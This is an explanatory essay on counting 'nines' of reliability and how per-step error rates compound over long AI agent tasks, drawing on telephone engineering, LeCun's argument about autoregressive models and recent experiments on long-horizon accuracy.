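# What further nines of reliability add above near-perfect accuracy

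## What is a "nine" of reliability?

Engineers often rate highly reliable systems by counting nines. Succeeding 90 percent of the time is one nine of reliability, 99 percent is two, and 99.9 percent is three. Each further nine makes failures ten times rarer. The practice comes from telephone and computer engineering. It now matters for artificial intelligence because companies have begun to have AI systems carry out long series of actions, drive cars, and do work that nobody checks.

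Success percentages are a poor way to describe improvements in near-perfect systems. A system that improves from 99 percent to 99.99 percent gains 0.99 of a percentage point, about as much as one that improves from 50 percent to 51 percent. But over a million attempts, the first system's failures fall from 10,000 to 100, a hundredfold reduction, while the second's fall from 500,000 to 490,000, a reduction of only 2 percent.

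If *p* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, then the failure rate is 1 − *p*, and

nines = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

A failure rate of 0.01 gives two nines and a failure rate of 0.0001 gives four. The number of nines can be fractional. Halving the failure rate adds about 0.3 of a nine, so 99.5 percent is 2.3 nines. Everyday usage is looser than the formula. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, calls 99.95 percent "three and a half nines", although the formula gives 3.3.

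| Success rate | Nines | Failure rate | Average attempts per failure | Odds of success | Points gained over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10% | 10 | 9 to 1 | – |
| 99% | 2 | 1% | 100 | 99 to 1 | 9 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 999 to 1 | 0.9 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 9,999 to 1 | 0.09 |
| 99.999% | 5 | 0.001% | 100,000 | 99,999 to 1 | 0.009 |

The number of attempts per failure is an average, and the time between failures depends on how busy the system is. *Five Nine Problems*, an essay by a software engineer, describes code that worked on every input except those whose checksum (a short number computed from the data to detect corruption) was zero. That is one input in 65,536, or 4.8 nines. Code review and some limited testing with random inputs missed the fault, but the code failed within an hour of deployment. At eighteen inputs a second, it would fail about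 once an hour on average.

The logarithm also follows from an assumption about how improvements combine. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) show this in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* for quantities such as a program's running time, and the argument also applies to failure rates. Let *x* be the factor by which a system has cut its failures, compared with a system that always fails, and let *f*(*x*) be the credit it earns. If one improvement cuts failures by a factor *x* and a later one cuts the remaining failures by a factor *y*, together they cut failures by a factor *xy*. Suppose that the credits should add up, so that *f*(*xy*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*). The only continuous functions that satisfy this are multiples of log *x*, and using base ten gives the number of nines. The result depends on the assumption that credits add up, which gives a cut from ten failures in a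 hundred to one the same credit as a cut from ten in a million to one. Someone who pays a fixed price for each failure would have no reason to value those two cuts equally.

### Correctness, availability and consistency

People use "reliable" for several different properties, and a number of nines means little until one knows which of them it refers to.

Correctness is the share of actions that come out right, while availability is the share of time a system is working. Jim Gray's *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985) defines availability as doing the right thing within the specified response time, and reliability, in a narrow sense of the word, as not doing the wrong thing. A cash machine that shuts down every Sunday has poor availability but may never have handed out the wrong sum.

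Nines of availability translate into time. According to Google's *Availability Table*, 99 percent allows 3.65 days of downtime a year, 99.9 percent allows 8.76 hours, 99.99 percent about 53 minutes and 99.999 percent a little over five minutes. Gray's formula for the same quantity is

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

where MTBF is the mean time between failures and MTTR the mean time to repair. By Gray's account, a well-managed transaction system of the 1980s failed about once every two weeks and stayed down for ninety minutes, which makes 99.6 percent. The formula offers two ways to do better. If the operators of such a system cut the ninety minutes to nine, they would gain a full nine of availability, and the system would still fail exactly as often as before. Correctness offers no such route. Once somebody has acted on a wrong answer, a quick restart doesn't help.

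Designers can even trade availability for correctness. Gray recommended building systems from "fail-fast" parts, which either work properly or stop. When such a part detects a fault, it stops to avoid a wrong result, which reduces its own availability.

Telephone engineers set separate targets for downtime and mishandled calls in the early 1960s, when Bell Laboratories developed the No. 1 ESS, an electronic switching machine for telephone exchanges. Downing, Nowak and Tuomenoksa described its maintenance plan in the Bell System Technical Journal (1964). The machine was to be down for no more than two hours in its forty-year life and to mishandle no more than 0.02 percent of calls. Kuhn (1997) calculates that two hours in forty years is a failure rate of 5.7 in a million, or slightly more than five nines. The target for calls comes to 3.7 nines. If an exchange only just met both limits, a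 caller would be about 35 times as likely to have a call mishandled as to find the exchange down.

Toy (1978), in *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors*, ranked the availability requirement of Bell's switches behind only those of spacecraft and US defence installations. Kuhn found that the US public telephone network as a whole averaged better than 99.999 percent availability between April 1992 and March 1994. Overloads caused 44 percent of the downtime in those two years. During an overload, calls in progress continue but new ones cannot start, so the network loses availability without handling any call incorrectly.

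The harm an outage does also depends on what happens to the work that was waiting. *No. 1 ESS ADF* (1970) describes a related Bell system that stored written messages and forwarded them, with the same downtime limit of two hours in forty years. The system kept its messages through even severe faults and could send them again once service resumed, so an outage only delayed them. An undetected bit error would change a message, and the system had a separate limit of one error in 100,000 transmitted bits.

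Availability and correctness are somewhat less distinct for modern internet services. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the company rarely finds uptime a useful measure, because a service that runs in many places around the world is nearly always at least partly up, so Google counts successful requests instead. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of 99.99 percent can return up to 250 errors a day and still meet it. Availability is then a rate per action, as correctness is, although a request can technically succeed and still return a wrong answer.

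Consistency is a separate property: whether the same task, run again under the same conditions, comes out the same way. The question arises especially for AI agents, programs in which an AI model carries out a series of actions using tools such as a web browser, because they may act differently each time they run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. Its measure of outcome consistency takes the success rate *p* on each task over repeated runs, computes (2*p* − 1)², and averages the result over all tasks.

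Imagine two agents that each succeed 90 percent of the time on a set of ten tasks. The steady one always completes nine of the tasks and always fails the tenth, so its consistency is a perfect 1. The erratic one succeeds nine times out of ten on every task, and its consistency is 0.8², or 0.64. Both have one nine of correctness. But the owner of the steady agent can give the tenth task to somebody else and have a flawless worker for the rest, while the owner of the erratic agent has no task that is safe to hand over. (The measure has an odd corner: an agent that fails at everything, every time, is perfectly consistent.)

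AI researchers often use "reliability" even more broadly. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists six dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability, safety, recoverability and governability. A count of nines is much narrower. It measures how rare one stated kind of failure is, but not how bad the failures are. Google compares an address book that sometimes fails to load profile pictures with one that sometimes shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. Both could have the same number of nines, but Google would take the second one offline until it had fixed the fault.

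### Steps and tasks

Even if we measure only correctness, we still have to define what counts as one attempt. Suppose somebody asks an AI agent to book a trip. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses a similar example, in which the agent has to check the times, baggage allowance and reviews for each flight, apply any discounts, and then choose by cost and travel time. Step accuracy is the probability that a single action is correct, while task success rate is the probability that the whole job ends correctly, with the right person holding a ticket for the right day.

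An agent can get nearly every step right and still fail the task. Suppose a booking takes twenty steps, and the agent writes down 21 May when the traveller asked for 12 May. It carries out the other nineteen steps correctly, but the traveller gets a useless ticket because the date is wrong. Sinha and colleagues count a step as accurate if it correctly updates the state left by the previous step, even if that state was already wrong. By that rule, the agent's step accuracy on this trip is 95 percent.

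It can also go the other way. An agent that enters the wrong date, notices, and corrects it before paying has failed at a step and succeeded at the task. (Sinha and colleagues use a stricter measure, which they call task accuracy, and which requires that the agent make no mistake anywhere along the way.)

Another weakness of step accuracy is that it depends on what someone chooses to count as a step. The twenty steps of the booking might consist of 2,000 clicks and keystrokes. If one error spoils the trip, accuracy is 1.3 nines when measured over the twenty steps but 3.3 nines when measured over the 2,000 clicks and keystrokes. A claim of "99.9 percent per step" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much work a step contains, and it is not comparable with a claim about whole tasks.

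The designers of the No. 1 ESS dealt with the same problem in hardware. To connect a call, a chain of units all had to work, including the central control, the program stores and the circuits that scanned the lines. If any unit failed, the caller would see it as a failure of the whole system. So the engineers applied their limit of two hours in forty years to the total downtime of all the units, which meant each unit had to be more reliable than the exchange as a whole.

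### Scores with a ceiling

Percent correct is a capped score, which means it cannot exceed a fixed maximum (100%) however good the system becomes. Individual test items are often capped too, because most benchmarks for AI agents (standard sets of test tasks) record only whether the agent passed or failed each task. Dong and colleagues describe a task in which the agent must speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query, passes it if the time is below a threshold, and discards the time. A query that barely passes earns the same mark as one that runs ten times faster.

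*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes accuracy as an average over a fixed set of test samples, each of which can contribute only a bounded amount. The average is therefore capped too. The paper calls a benchmark saturated when the best systems are close to its ceiling and their scores no longer differ by more than statistical noise.

The database query hides how far a success exceeded the threshold, while percent correct near 100 hides how rare failures have become. The last percentage point has room for unlimited further nines. Starting from 99 percent, the next nine takes up 0.9 of that point, the one after it 0.09, and the one after that 0.009. The infinite series 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 + … adds up to exactly 1. A system that fails once in a thousand attempts and one that fails once in a billion both fit inside that point. Their failure rates differ by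 a factor of a million, but a chart that rounds to whole percentages shows 100 for both.

The number of questions on a test limits even further how many nines it can measure. With 1,000 questions, the smallest nonzero failure rate it can show is one in 1,000. A system with three nines will miss about one question on average, while systems with five nines and nine nines will both nearly always score 100%.

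Still, the percentage is sometimes the right measure. Google gives the example of a service that earns $1 million from equally valuable requests. Going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent availability lets another 0.09 percent of requests succeed, which is worth $900, so the extra nine is not worth buying if it costs more than that. The tenfold cut in failures adds no further value. But this calculation assumes that a failure loses only the value of the failed request, and in a longer task one failed step can also waste all the other steps.

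## How much longer a chain of actions does each nine allow?

Suppose that every step of a task has to come out right, that nothing can repair a wrong step, and that each step succeeds with the same probability *p* whatever happened before it. The chance of getting through two steps is then *p* × *p*, and for *n* steps

task success rate = *pⁿ*

Reliability engineers use the same rule for machines in which every part has to work. If each step of the twenty-step travel booking is 99 percent accurate, the whole task succeeds 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰). At 99.99 percent per step, it succeeds 99.8 percent of the time.

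We can also start from the success rate *s* that somebody demands and ask how long a task may be before the system falls below it. Setting *pᴴ* = *s* and taking logarithms of both sides gives *H* ln *p* = ln *s*, so

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

*H* is the horizon length. The formula is Proposition 1 of the paper by Sinha and colleagues, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. When *p* is close to 1, ln *p* is very nearly −(1 − *p*). At 99 percent, for instance, it is −0.01005, where the approximation gives −0.01. Hence

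*H* ≈ ln(1/*s*) / (1 − *p*)

The numerator of this fraction depends only on the success rate required for the whole task, and the denominator is the failure rate of a single step. Each further nine divides the denominator by ten, so the horizon becomes ten times longer whether the task must succeed half the time or 99 percent of the time.

| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 90% success | Horizon at 99% success | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 1,000-step task |
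|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 | under 1 | 34.9% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 | 90.4% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 | 99.0% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,053 | 100 | 99.9% | 90.5% |
| 99.999% | 69,314 | 10,536 | 1,005 | 99.99% | 99.0% |

Raising the required success rate for the whole task from 50 to 90 percent shortens the horizon by a factor of 6.6, and going from 90 to 99 percent shortens it by another factor of ten. As long as failures are rare, a task of *n* steps fails about *n* times as often as a single step, so it has about log₁₀ *n* fewer nines. For example, a thousand-step task has about one nine of reliability if each step has four.

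The benefit of more nines therefore depends on the length of the task. On a ten-step task, going from 99 to 99.99 percent step accuracy raises the success rate from 90.4 to 99.9 percent. Failures become almost a hundred times rarer, but the less reliable system already succeeds most of the time. On a 1,000-step task, the same improvement raises the success rate from nearly zero to 90 percent. On a 100,000-step task, it makes hardly any difference, because even the better system succeeds only 0.005 percent of the time. The gap between the two success rates is widest at about 460 steps, where they are 1 and 95 percent.

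### Shrinking gains in accuracy

Doubling the horizon requires halving the failure rate, so each doubling needs half the accuracy gain of the last. At 99 percent step accuracy, the horizon is 69 steps (at 50 percent success). Another half a point, to 99.5 percent, makes it 138. The next quarter of a point, to 99.75 percent, makes it 277, and the next eighth makes it 554. On a chart of step accuracy, the system would appear to have almost stopped improving. Sinha and colleagues call this an illusion of diminishing returns. They argue that returns diminish for single-step accuracy but not for the length of task the system can complete.

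The same gain in accuracy also lengthens the horizon more when accuracy is already higher. An extra 0.01 percentage points adds less than one step at 99 percent, 77 steps at 99.9 percent, and about 3,500 steps at 99.98 percent.

Sinha and colleagues had leading models of 2025 look up a series of numbers and add them together in a single reply, and searched for the longest series that each model could sum correctly at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The formula converts those lengths to step accuracies of about 99.99, 99.95 and 99.81 percent. These are inferences, since the formula's assumptions may not hold for the models. But if they are roughly right, all three models would score within a fifth of a percentage point of each other on a test of single steps, although GPT-5 could handle series eighteen times as long as Gemini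 2.5 Pro could.

Sinha and colleagues also argue that, because employers often pay people for their time, an AI agent's value may depend on how long a task it can take over. If so, short tests understate the benefit of further investment. I think this economic argument is weaker than the arithmetic.

It holds for work done as one unbroken chain. If a client can split the work into ten-step pieces and check each one, an agent with 99 percent step accuracy can already do most of it.

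As step accuracy *p* rises, the horizon grows hyperbolically, in proportion to 1/(1 − *p*). It grows exponentially over time only if developers keep halving the failure rate at regular intervals. Sinha and colleagues calculate that if the horizon starts at one step, *p* must equal 2 to the power −1/2ᵗ after *t* doublings. That is 50 percent at the start, 71 percent after one doubling, 84 percent after two and 99.93 percent after ten. As a real-world example, they cite the evaluation group METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI agents complete half the time was doubling about every seven months. If longer tasks just contain more steps of the same kind, that pace requires another nine every 23 months.

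Those nines take computing power to reach. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), error rates typically fall as a power of the compute used, so they fall exponentially over time only while compute grows exponentially. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the effect on task length. In its model, if compute for research and development grows half as fast, so does the horizon. This complicates the claim that diminishing returns are an illusion. If the failure rate were inversely proportional to the square root of compute, each doubling of the horizon would take four times as much compute, and each nine a hundred times as much. The capped score would still hide most of the progress, but each added unit of compute would also yield fewer extra steps than the one before.

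### LeCun's argument from the same formula

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning then at Meta and New York University, had already used the formula to reach a much gloomier conclusion. In his slides for a March 2023 debate on whether AI systems need sensory grounding to understand anything, he claimed that autoregressive language models are "doomed".

An autoregressive model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the text so far, including its own earlier output. LeCun let *e* be the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which is *pⁿ* with each token as a step. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) calculates that if *e* is 1 percent, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens. If *e* is 0.1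 percent, it halves about every 700 tokens, or roughly a page of text.

LeCun said that training on human feedback might reduce *e* but would leave the exponential decay in place, according to *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a Japanese wiki page on Scrapbox that reproduces his posts on the subject. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He has kept to that conclusion, and in a talk reported by Brown University (2026) he dismissed the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS".

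LeCun and Sinha's group agree on the mathematics. The success rate, *pⁿ*, approaches zero as the task gets longer if *p* is fixed below 1, and approaches 1 as *p* approaches 1 if the length is fixed. It depends almost entirely on *n*(1 − *p*), the expected number of errors over the whole task. A task with one expected error succeeds about 37 percent of the time, and a task with a tenth of an expected error succeeds about 90 percent of the time. LeCun holds the error rate fixed and lengthens the task, while Sinha and colleagues hold the success rate fixed and lower the error rate.

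*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes a defender of LeCun's argument who complained that halving the error rate, "a truly outstanding feat", "merely doubles" the length of coherent text. Sinha and colleagues are optimistic because of the same doubling.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that none of the AI models it tested had perfect step accuracy on any non-trivial task. It concludes that every model must fall below any fixed reliability target if the task is long enough. This follows from the formula, but it reveals little about how useful a model is, because even a system with six nines of step accuracy would fall below 50 percent success after about 693,000 steps.

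### Can step accuracy keep rising?

LeCun's formula puts no lower limit on the error rate *e*. A lower limit would also cap the horizon. If the error rate could never fall below 0.5 percent, for example, no system could complete more than 138 steps with at least a 50 percent chance of success.

In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) argues that some kinds of work limit how reliable a model can be. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as the fraction of the uncertainty about the correct output that the input resolves. The ceiling is 1 for arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programming, because the input determines what counts as correct. A factual question may have a lower ceiling because the model lacks some information, but supplying that information can raise it to 1. The ceiling for creative writing is always below 1 because correctness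 depends partly on taste.

Majumdar also proves a result close to LeCun's. If every step has at least a fixed chance of taking the output outside the acceptable range, the probability of success falls at least exponentially with length. The proof assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier mistake. Together, these results support LeCun's pessimism about tasks with irreducible ambiguity, but they allow any number of nines in mathematics and well-specified code.

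A ceiling of 1 does not guarantee that training will get a model there. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that the compounding argument depends on the assumption that the model has learned to predict each token accurately. They built a simple task where training does not achieve this. The model receives a map of several roads leading out from a centre and must write the route to a given destination. Only the first turning is difficult, because each stop after that leads to only one other. But during training the model sees the correct route up to the stop it has to predict, so it learns to look up the next stop and never learns which road to choose. Both types of model they tested failed. Training the model to predict several tokens at once solved the problem in some settings.

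*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a more optimistic account of the general case. It analyses language-model training as a form of imitation, and its theory suggests that compounding errors come from shortcomings in architecture, data or optimisation rather than from a fundamental limit of next-token prediction. If so, developers can keep reducing *e*, though the theory doesn't predict how quickly.

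### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that step accuracy is constant, errors are independent, every step is necessary, and errors are never corrected. Sinha and colleagues use it as an illustration, and in their own experiments models depart from it.

If the steps are independent, the formula always overestimates the success rate when a model is less accurate on some steps than on others. In a ten-step version of the road task with five roads, a model that guesses the first turning and gets the other nine steps right has an average step accuracy of 92 percent. The formula gives a success rate of 43 percent, but the model succeeds 20 percent of the time.

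Errors that cluster have the opposite effect. If an agent misunderstands one job in a hundred and gets every step of it wrong, but does all its other jobs perfectly, its step accuracy is 99 percent. Its task success rate is also 99 percent, even on jobs of 1,000 steps, where the formula predicts 0.004 percent.

The assumption that every step is necessary is especially doubtful when the steps are tokens. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite evidence that only about 9 percent of the tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. They propose separate error rates for these key tokens and for the rest:

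P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*ₖₑᵧ)ᵏ × (1 − *e*ₙₒₙ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where *k* is the number of key tokens. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, 90 of them key, and the model makes errors only on those, at a rate of 0.1 percent. The text then comes out right 91 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent if all 1,000 tokens carried that risk.

If key tokens always make up 9 percent of the text, success still falls exponentially with length, but about eleven times more slowly. In Arbuzov and colleagues' model, success avoids exponential decay only if *k* grows more slowly than *n*. They suggest that even a book-length argument may depend on a limited number of critical decisions, but acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark. The idea also seems to fit some work less well, such as a payroll run, where each additional employee adds another payment that has to be right.

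The number of steps may not be fixed either. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into an eighty-operation one. If each extra operation could also ruin the task, a step accuracy of 99 percent would give a success rate of 45 percent instead of 82 percent.

LeCun's conclusion depends most on the assumption that errors are permanent. A commenter on the LessWrong essay objected that a model can write a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. Bachmann and Nagarajan likewise suggest that a program around the model could check for errors and backtrack.

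Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which a system moves between being on track and off track. If it goes off track with probability *e* at each step and returns with probability *r*, its chance of being on track settles at *r*/(*r* + *e*). With *e* at 1 percent and *r* at 10 percent, that chance is 91 percent however long the task is, so the horizon at 50 percent success is unlimited. Adding another nine by cutting *e* to 0.1 percent raises the chance to 99 percent.

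Error correction only works for errors that the system can detect and undo, and a payment to the wrong person may not be one of them. When the system can correct its errors, it can complete much longer chains of actions than the accuracy of a single attempt would allow. By the original formula, a system needs 99.99993 percent accuracy per step to have an even chance of completing a million steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a task of that length by dividing it into very small steps and correcting errors along the way.

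## Do the errors of AI systems compound as the formula says?

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant from step to step and that errors are independent. Researchers have tested both assumptions by giving language models long jobs made up of easy steps. In most of these experiments, accuracy fell as the job went on, and errors came in clusters.

### The running-sum experiment

To test whether models can carry out a plan, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with only the new total. If the first two words are *alarm* (88) and *coach* (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

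They ran 100 such series on seven open models, four from Alibaba's Qwen3 family (4 to 32 billion parameters) and three from Google's Gemma3 family (4 to 27 billion). All except the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best of the seven, Qwen3-32B, made an error in more than half of its series within 15 turns. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99 percent would have 86 percent of its series error-free after 15 turns. A constant accuracy of 95.5 percent would leave only half of them error-free.

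Larger models lasted many more turns, although most of the smaller ones also looked nearly perfect on the first step. A single-step test would have missed most of this difference.

The models were almost perfectly accurate, even over long runs, when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. They did worse when they had to keep a running total. Accuracy declined slowly if the experimenters supplied each number to add, and much faster if the model had to look up the number itself.

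### Self-conditioning

The models also became less accurate on individual turns as a series went on. Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations. One was that the conversation was getting longer, and models often handle long texts less well. The other was that the conversation contained more and more of the model's own errors, which might lead it to make others.

To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An error carried over from an earlier turn did not count again.

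Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the experimenters planted more errors in the history, an effect they called self-conditioning. Larger models handled length better, and very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history. But even these models became less accurate when the history contained errors.

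A plausible reason is that developers first train language models to predict how a text continues, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency helps a model pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) describes a similar experiment on long written answers, which found the same two effects. Models were less accurate after a passage with more errors, and also after a longer passage with the same share of errors.

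Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues switched on the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its working before it answers. Accuracy at turn 100 was then about the same whatever the history contained, even if every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest two possible reasons. Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding correct results, which may weaken the tendency to continue the pattern of the preceding text. The software also deletes the working from earlier turns, so the model produces each answer without its earlier working. The researchers read the working and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

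Other remedies were more limited. Gemma3 models told to think step by step, without the special training, still self-conditioned. Asking models to check their previous total helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks soon filled the context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in). The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked well, but only because the latest total contains everything the model needs to continue.

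A series is spoiled at its first error, and self-conditioning starts only after that, so it can't explain why Qwen3-32B had spoiled half its series by turn 15. If errors are permanent, the success rate depends only on the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. Self-conditioning matters in jobs where an agent could still recover or where partly correct work has some value, because it makes the agent less accurate just when it has an error to correct.

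Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more realistic work, using another group's notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They found what looked like self-conditioning in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33 percent on WebShop (a simulated shop), and 48 percent on ALFWorld (text-based household tasks). These estimates are rough because people can often disagree about whether a step in such a task was wrong.

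### Longer chains with reasoning

Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in a single reply. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers without it, while the leading models of 2025 used it to complete the much longer series described earlier, up to GPT-5's 2,176 steps. Those models are now several generations old.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, a newer paper, Pai and Xian (2026) used a less forgiving task. They had OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b compute a text's MD5 hash, a standard digital fingerprint, through 196 successive tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers correctly from each call to the next, and a single wrong digit would ruin the result.

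Of the 34 runs that produced an answer, 21 (62 percent) were exactly right, which implies a step accuracy of 99.75 percent under the formula. Another 71 runs never produced an answer, because the model went in circles or stopped early, or because the researchers abandoned a trial run during development. If all of those count as failures, the success rate is 20 percent and the implied step accuracy is 99.2 percent.

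Some of the errors followed a pattern. In seven of the longer runs, the model skipped from round 39 of the calculation to round 48, leaving out the second half of a block of sixteen rounds, and none of those runs succeeded. A formula that assumes the same error rate at every step does not account for errors that recur at a particular step.

The model also needed to see its own earlier reasoning. When the software removed it, the runs usually broke down within the first 12 to 24 calls. This seems to conflict with the idea that deleting old reasoning protects models from their past errors. The tasks may explain the difference, since a running total is one number, visible in the last reply, while the MD5 calculation also requires the model to follow a procedure with several parts.

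### Does accuracy fall during a run?

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* tested six open models, with 1.2 to 671 billion parameters, and three proprietary ones in 10,664 runs. The tasks were to keep account balances, track a variable, apply a series of edits to a short string, and follow a hidden chain of links with a tool. The formula's exponential decay fitted the results better than the alternatives in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. But in the longer runs, average step accuracy fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last.

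That fall is weaker evidence of a rising hazard rate than it appears, because the averages include steps taken after a run had already gone wrong. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, so some of the later errors may be consequences of it.

The link-following task gives a clearer sign that the formula can be too optimistic. Seven of the nine models were perfect on chains of two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time on chains of sixteen. Qwen2.5-72B completed every chain of two or four links and 87 percent of those with eight. The formula would then predict 75 percent at sixteen links, and the model managed 13 percent. (All the success rates on this task are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs for each. That is too few for a precise curve, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop.)

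The study also found that shortening the history made performance decline faster, although hiding old turns had helped in the running-sum experiment.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) measured the hazard rate directly and separately for different parts of a job. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed 400 records one at a time in each of 20 runs. For each record, the model had to write the number of records processed so far, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

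The hazard rate for duplicates rose from 0.19 percent per step in the first half of the run to 1.1 percent in the second. For copying and adding, it stayed between 0.37 and 0.49 percent. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

Duplicates were harder to recognise late in the run, because some codes repeated ones from 150 or 300 records earlier and there were many more old codes to confuse with new ones. When a code had appeared only 5 or 40 records before, the model missed the repeat no more often in the second half than in the first. The hazard rate can therefore rise because later steps are harder, even if the model gets no worse at steps of the same difficulty.

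Serval also planted an error by adding 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier replies. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. It then added one correctly at each step, so the error persisted but caused no new ones. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, the model returned to the true count within two steps.

Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026), in *Staying on Task*, tested seven open models on much longer output, with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. The models had to transform each item in a document, for example by solving a sum, sorting a few identifiers or rearranging a table. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best of the seven, got 90.9 percent of items right when input and output together totalled about 4,000 tokens, and 55.4 percent at 128,000 tokens.

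Part of that fall comes from the scoring. Some documents had no item numbers, so the researchers matched answers to questions by position. If a model skipped one line, every later answer was in the wrong place, and that one mistake could count as hundreds of errors.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested models on more realistic work in *Beyond pass@1*. They assembled 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, and ran ten open models on them, 23,392 runs in total. On average the models completed 76.3 percent of the tasks that would take a person up to five minutes, and 52.1 percent of those that would take two hours or more.

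They conclude that reliability falls faster than the formula predicts, but their own figures mostly show the opposite. They assume that tasks that take a person between half an hour and two hours have about four times as many steps as the shortest tasks, so the predicted success rate is the fourth power of the rate on the shortest tasks. Calculated separately for each model, the predictions average 46 percent, while the models' actual average was 50.5 percent. Eight of the ten models did better than predicted. Qwen3 30B, which the paper uses as an example of rapid decline, did clearly worse, with a success rate of 22 percent instead of the predicted 33.

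The comparison is rough because the long tasks involve different work from the short ones, and the time a person would need is a poor guide to the number of steps. Some document tasks that would take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls. On a scale that gives partial credit, the average score for document tasks fell from 0.74 to 0.71 between the shortest and longest groups, while the score for programming fell from 0.90 to 0.44.

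The models in these experiments were far from 99.99 percent accuracy. The average step accuracy in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* was 61 percent, or 0.4 of a nine. DeepSeek V4 Flash had about one nine on its shortest documents. Serval's model had about 2.4 nines for copying and adding, and the MD5 runs that finished imply 2.6. Most of the models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and many ran with reasoning off.

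Newer models still fail at long tasks. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) built 105 tasks for agents that type commands into a computer. Each part of a task starts from the state in which the previous part left the machine. They tested six models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and none passed half of the tasks. But each part is a substantial job with several chances to go wrong, so the result does not measure how accurate these models are on a single simple step.

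### Why an average accuracy is not a step accuracy

A model that processes 99 percent of invoices correctly may have a 1 percent chance of error on every invoice, or it may always fail on the 1 percent that are in a foreign currency and get the rest right.

Suppose the invoices come in 1,000 batches of 100, and a batch is useful only if every invoice in it is right. The 100,000 invoices contain 1,000 errors, an average of one per batch. If each invoice has the same 1% chance of error, independent of the others, then 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the batches, or about 366, have no errors.

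If the errors are all on foreign invoices, the number of spoiled batches depends on how those invoices are distributed. If they are scattered at random, they spoil about as many batches as random errors would. But if they all come from one overseas office and fill ten whole batches, the other 990 batches have no errors.

| How the 1,000 errors fall | Batches spoiled | Batches intact |
|---|---|---|
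| Exactly one in every batch | 1,000 | 0% |
| Independently at random | about 634 | 36.6% |
| Ten in each affected batch | 100 | 90% |
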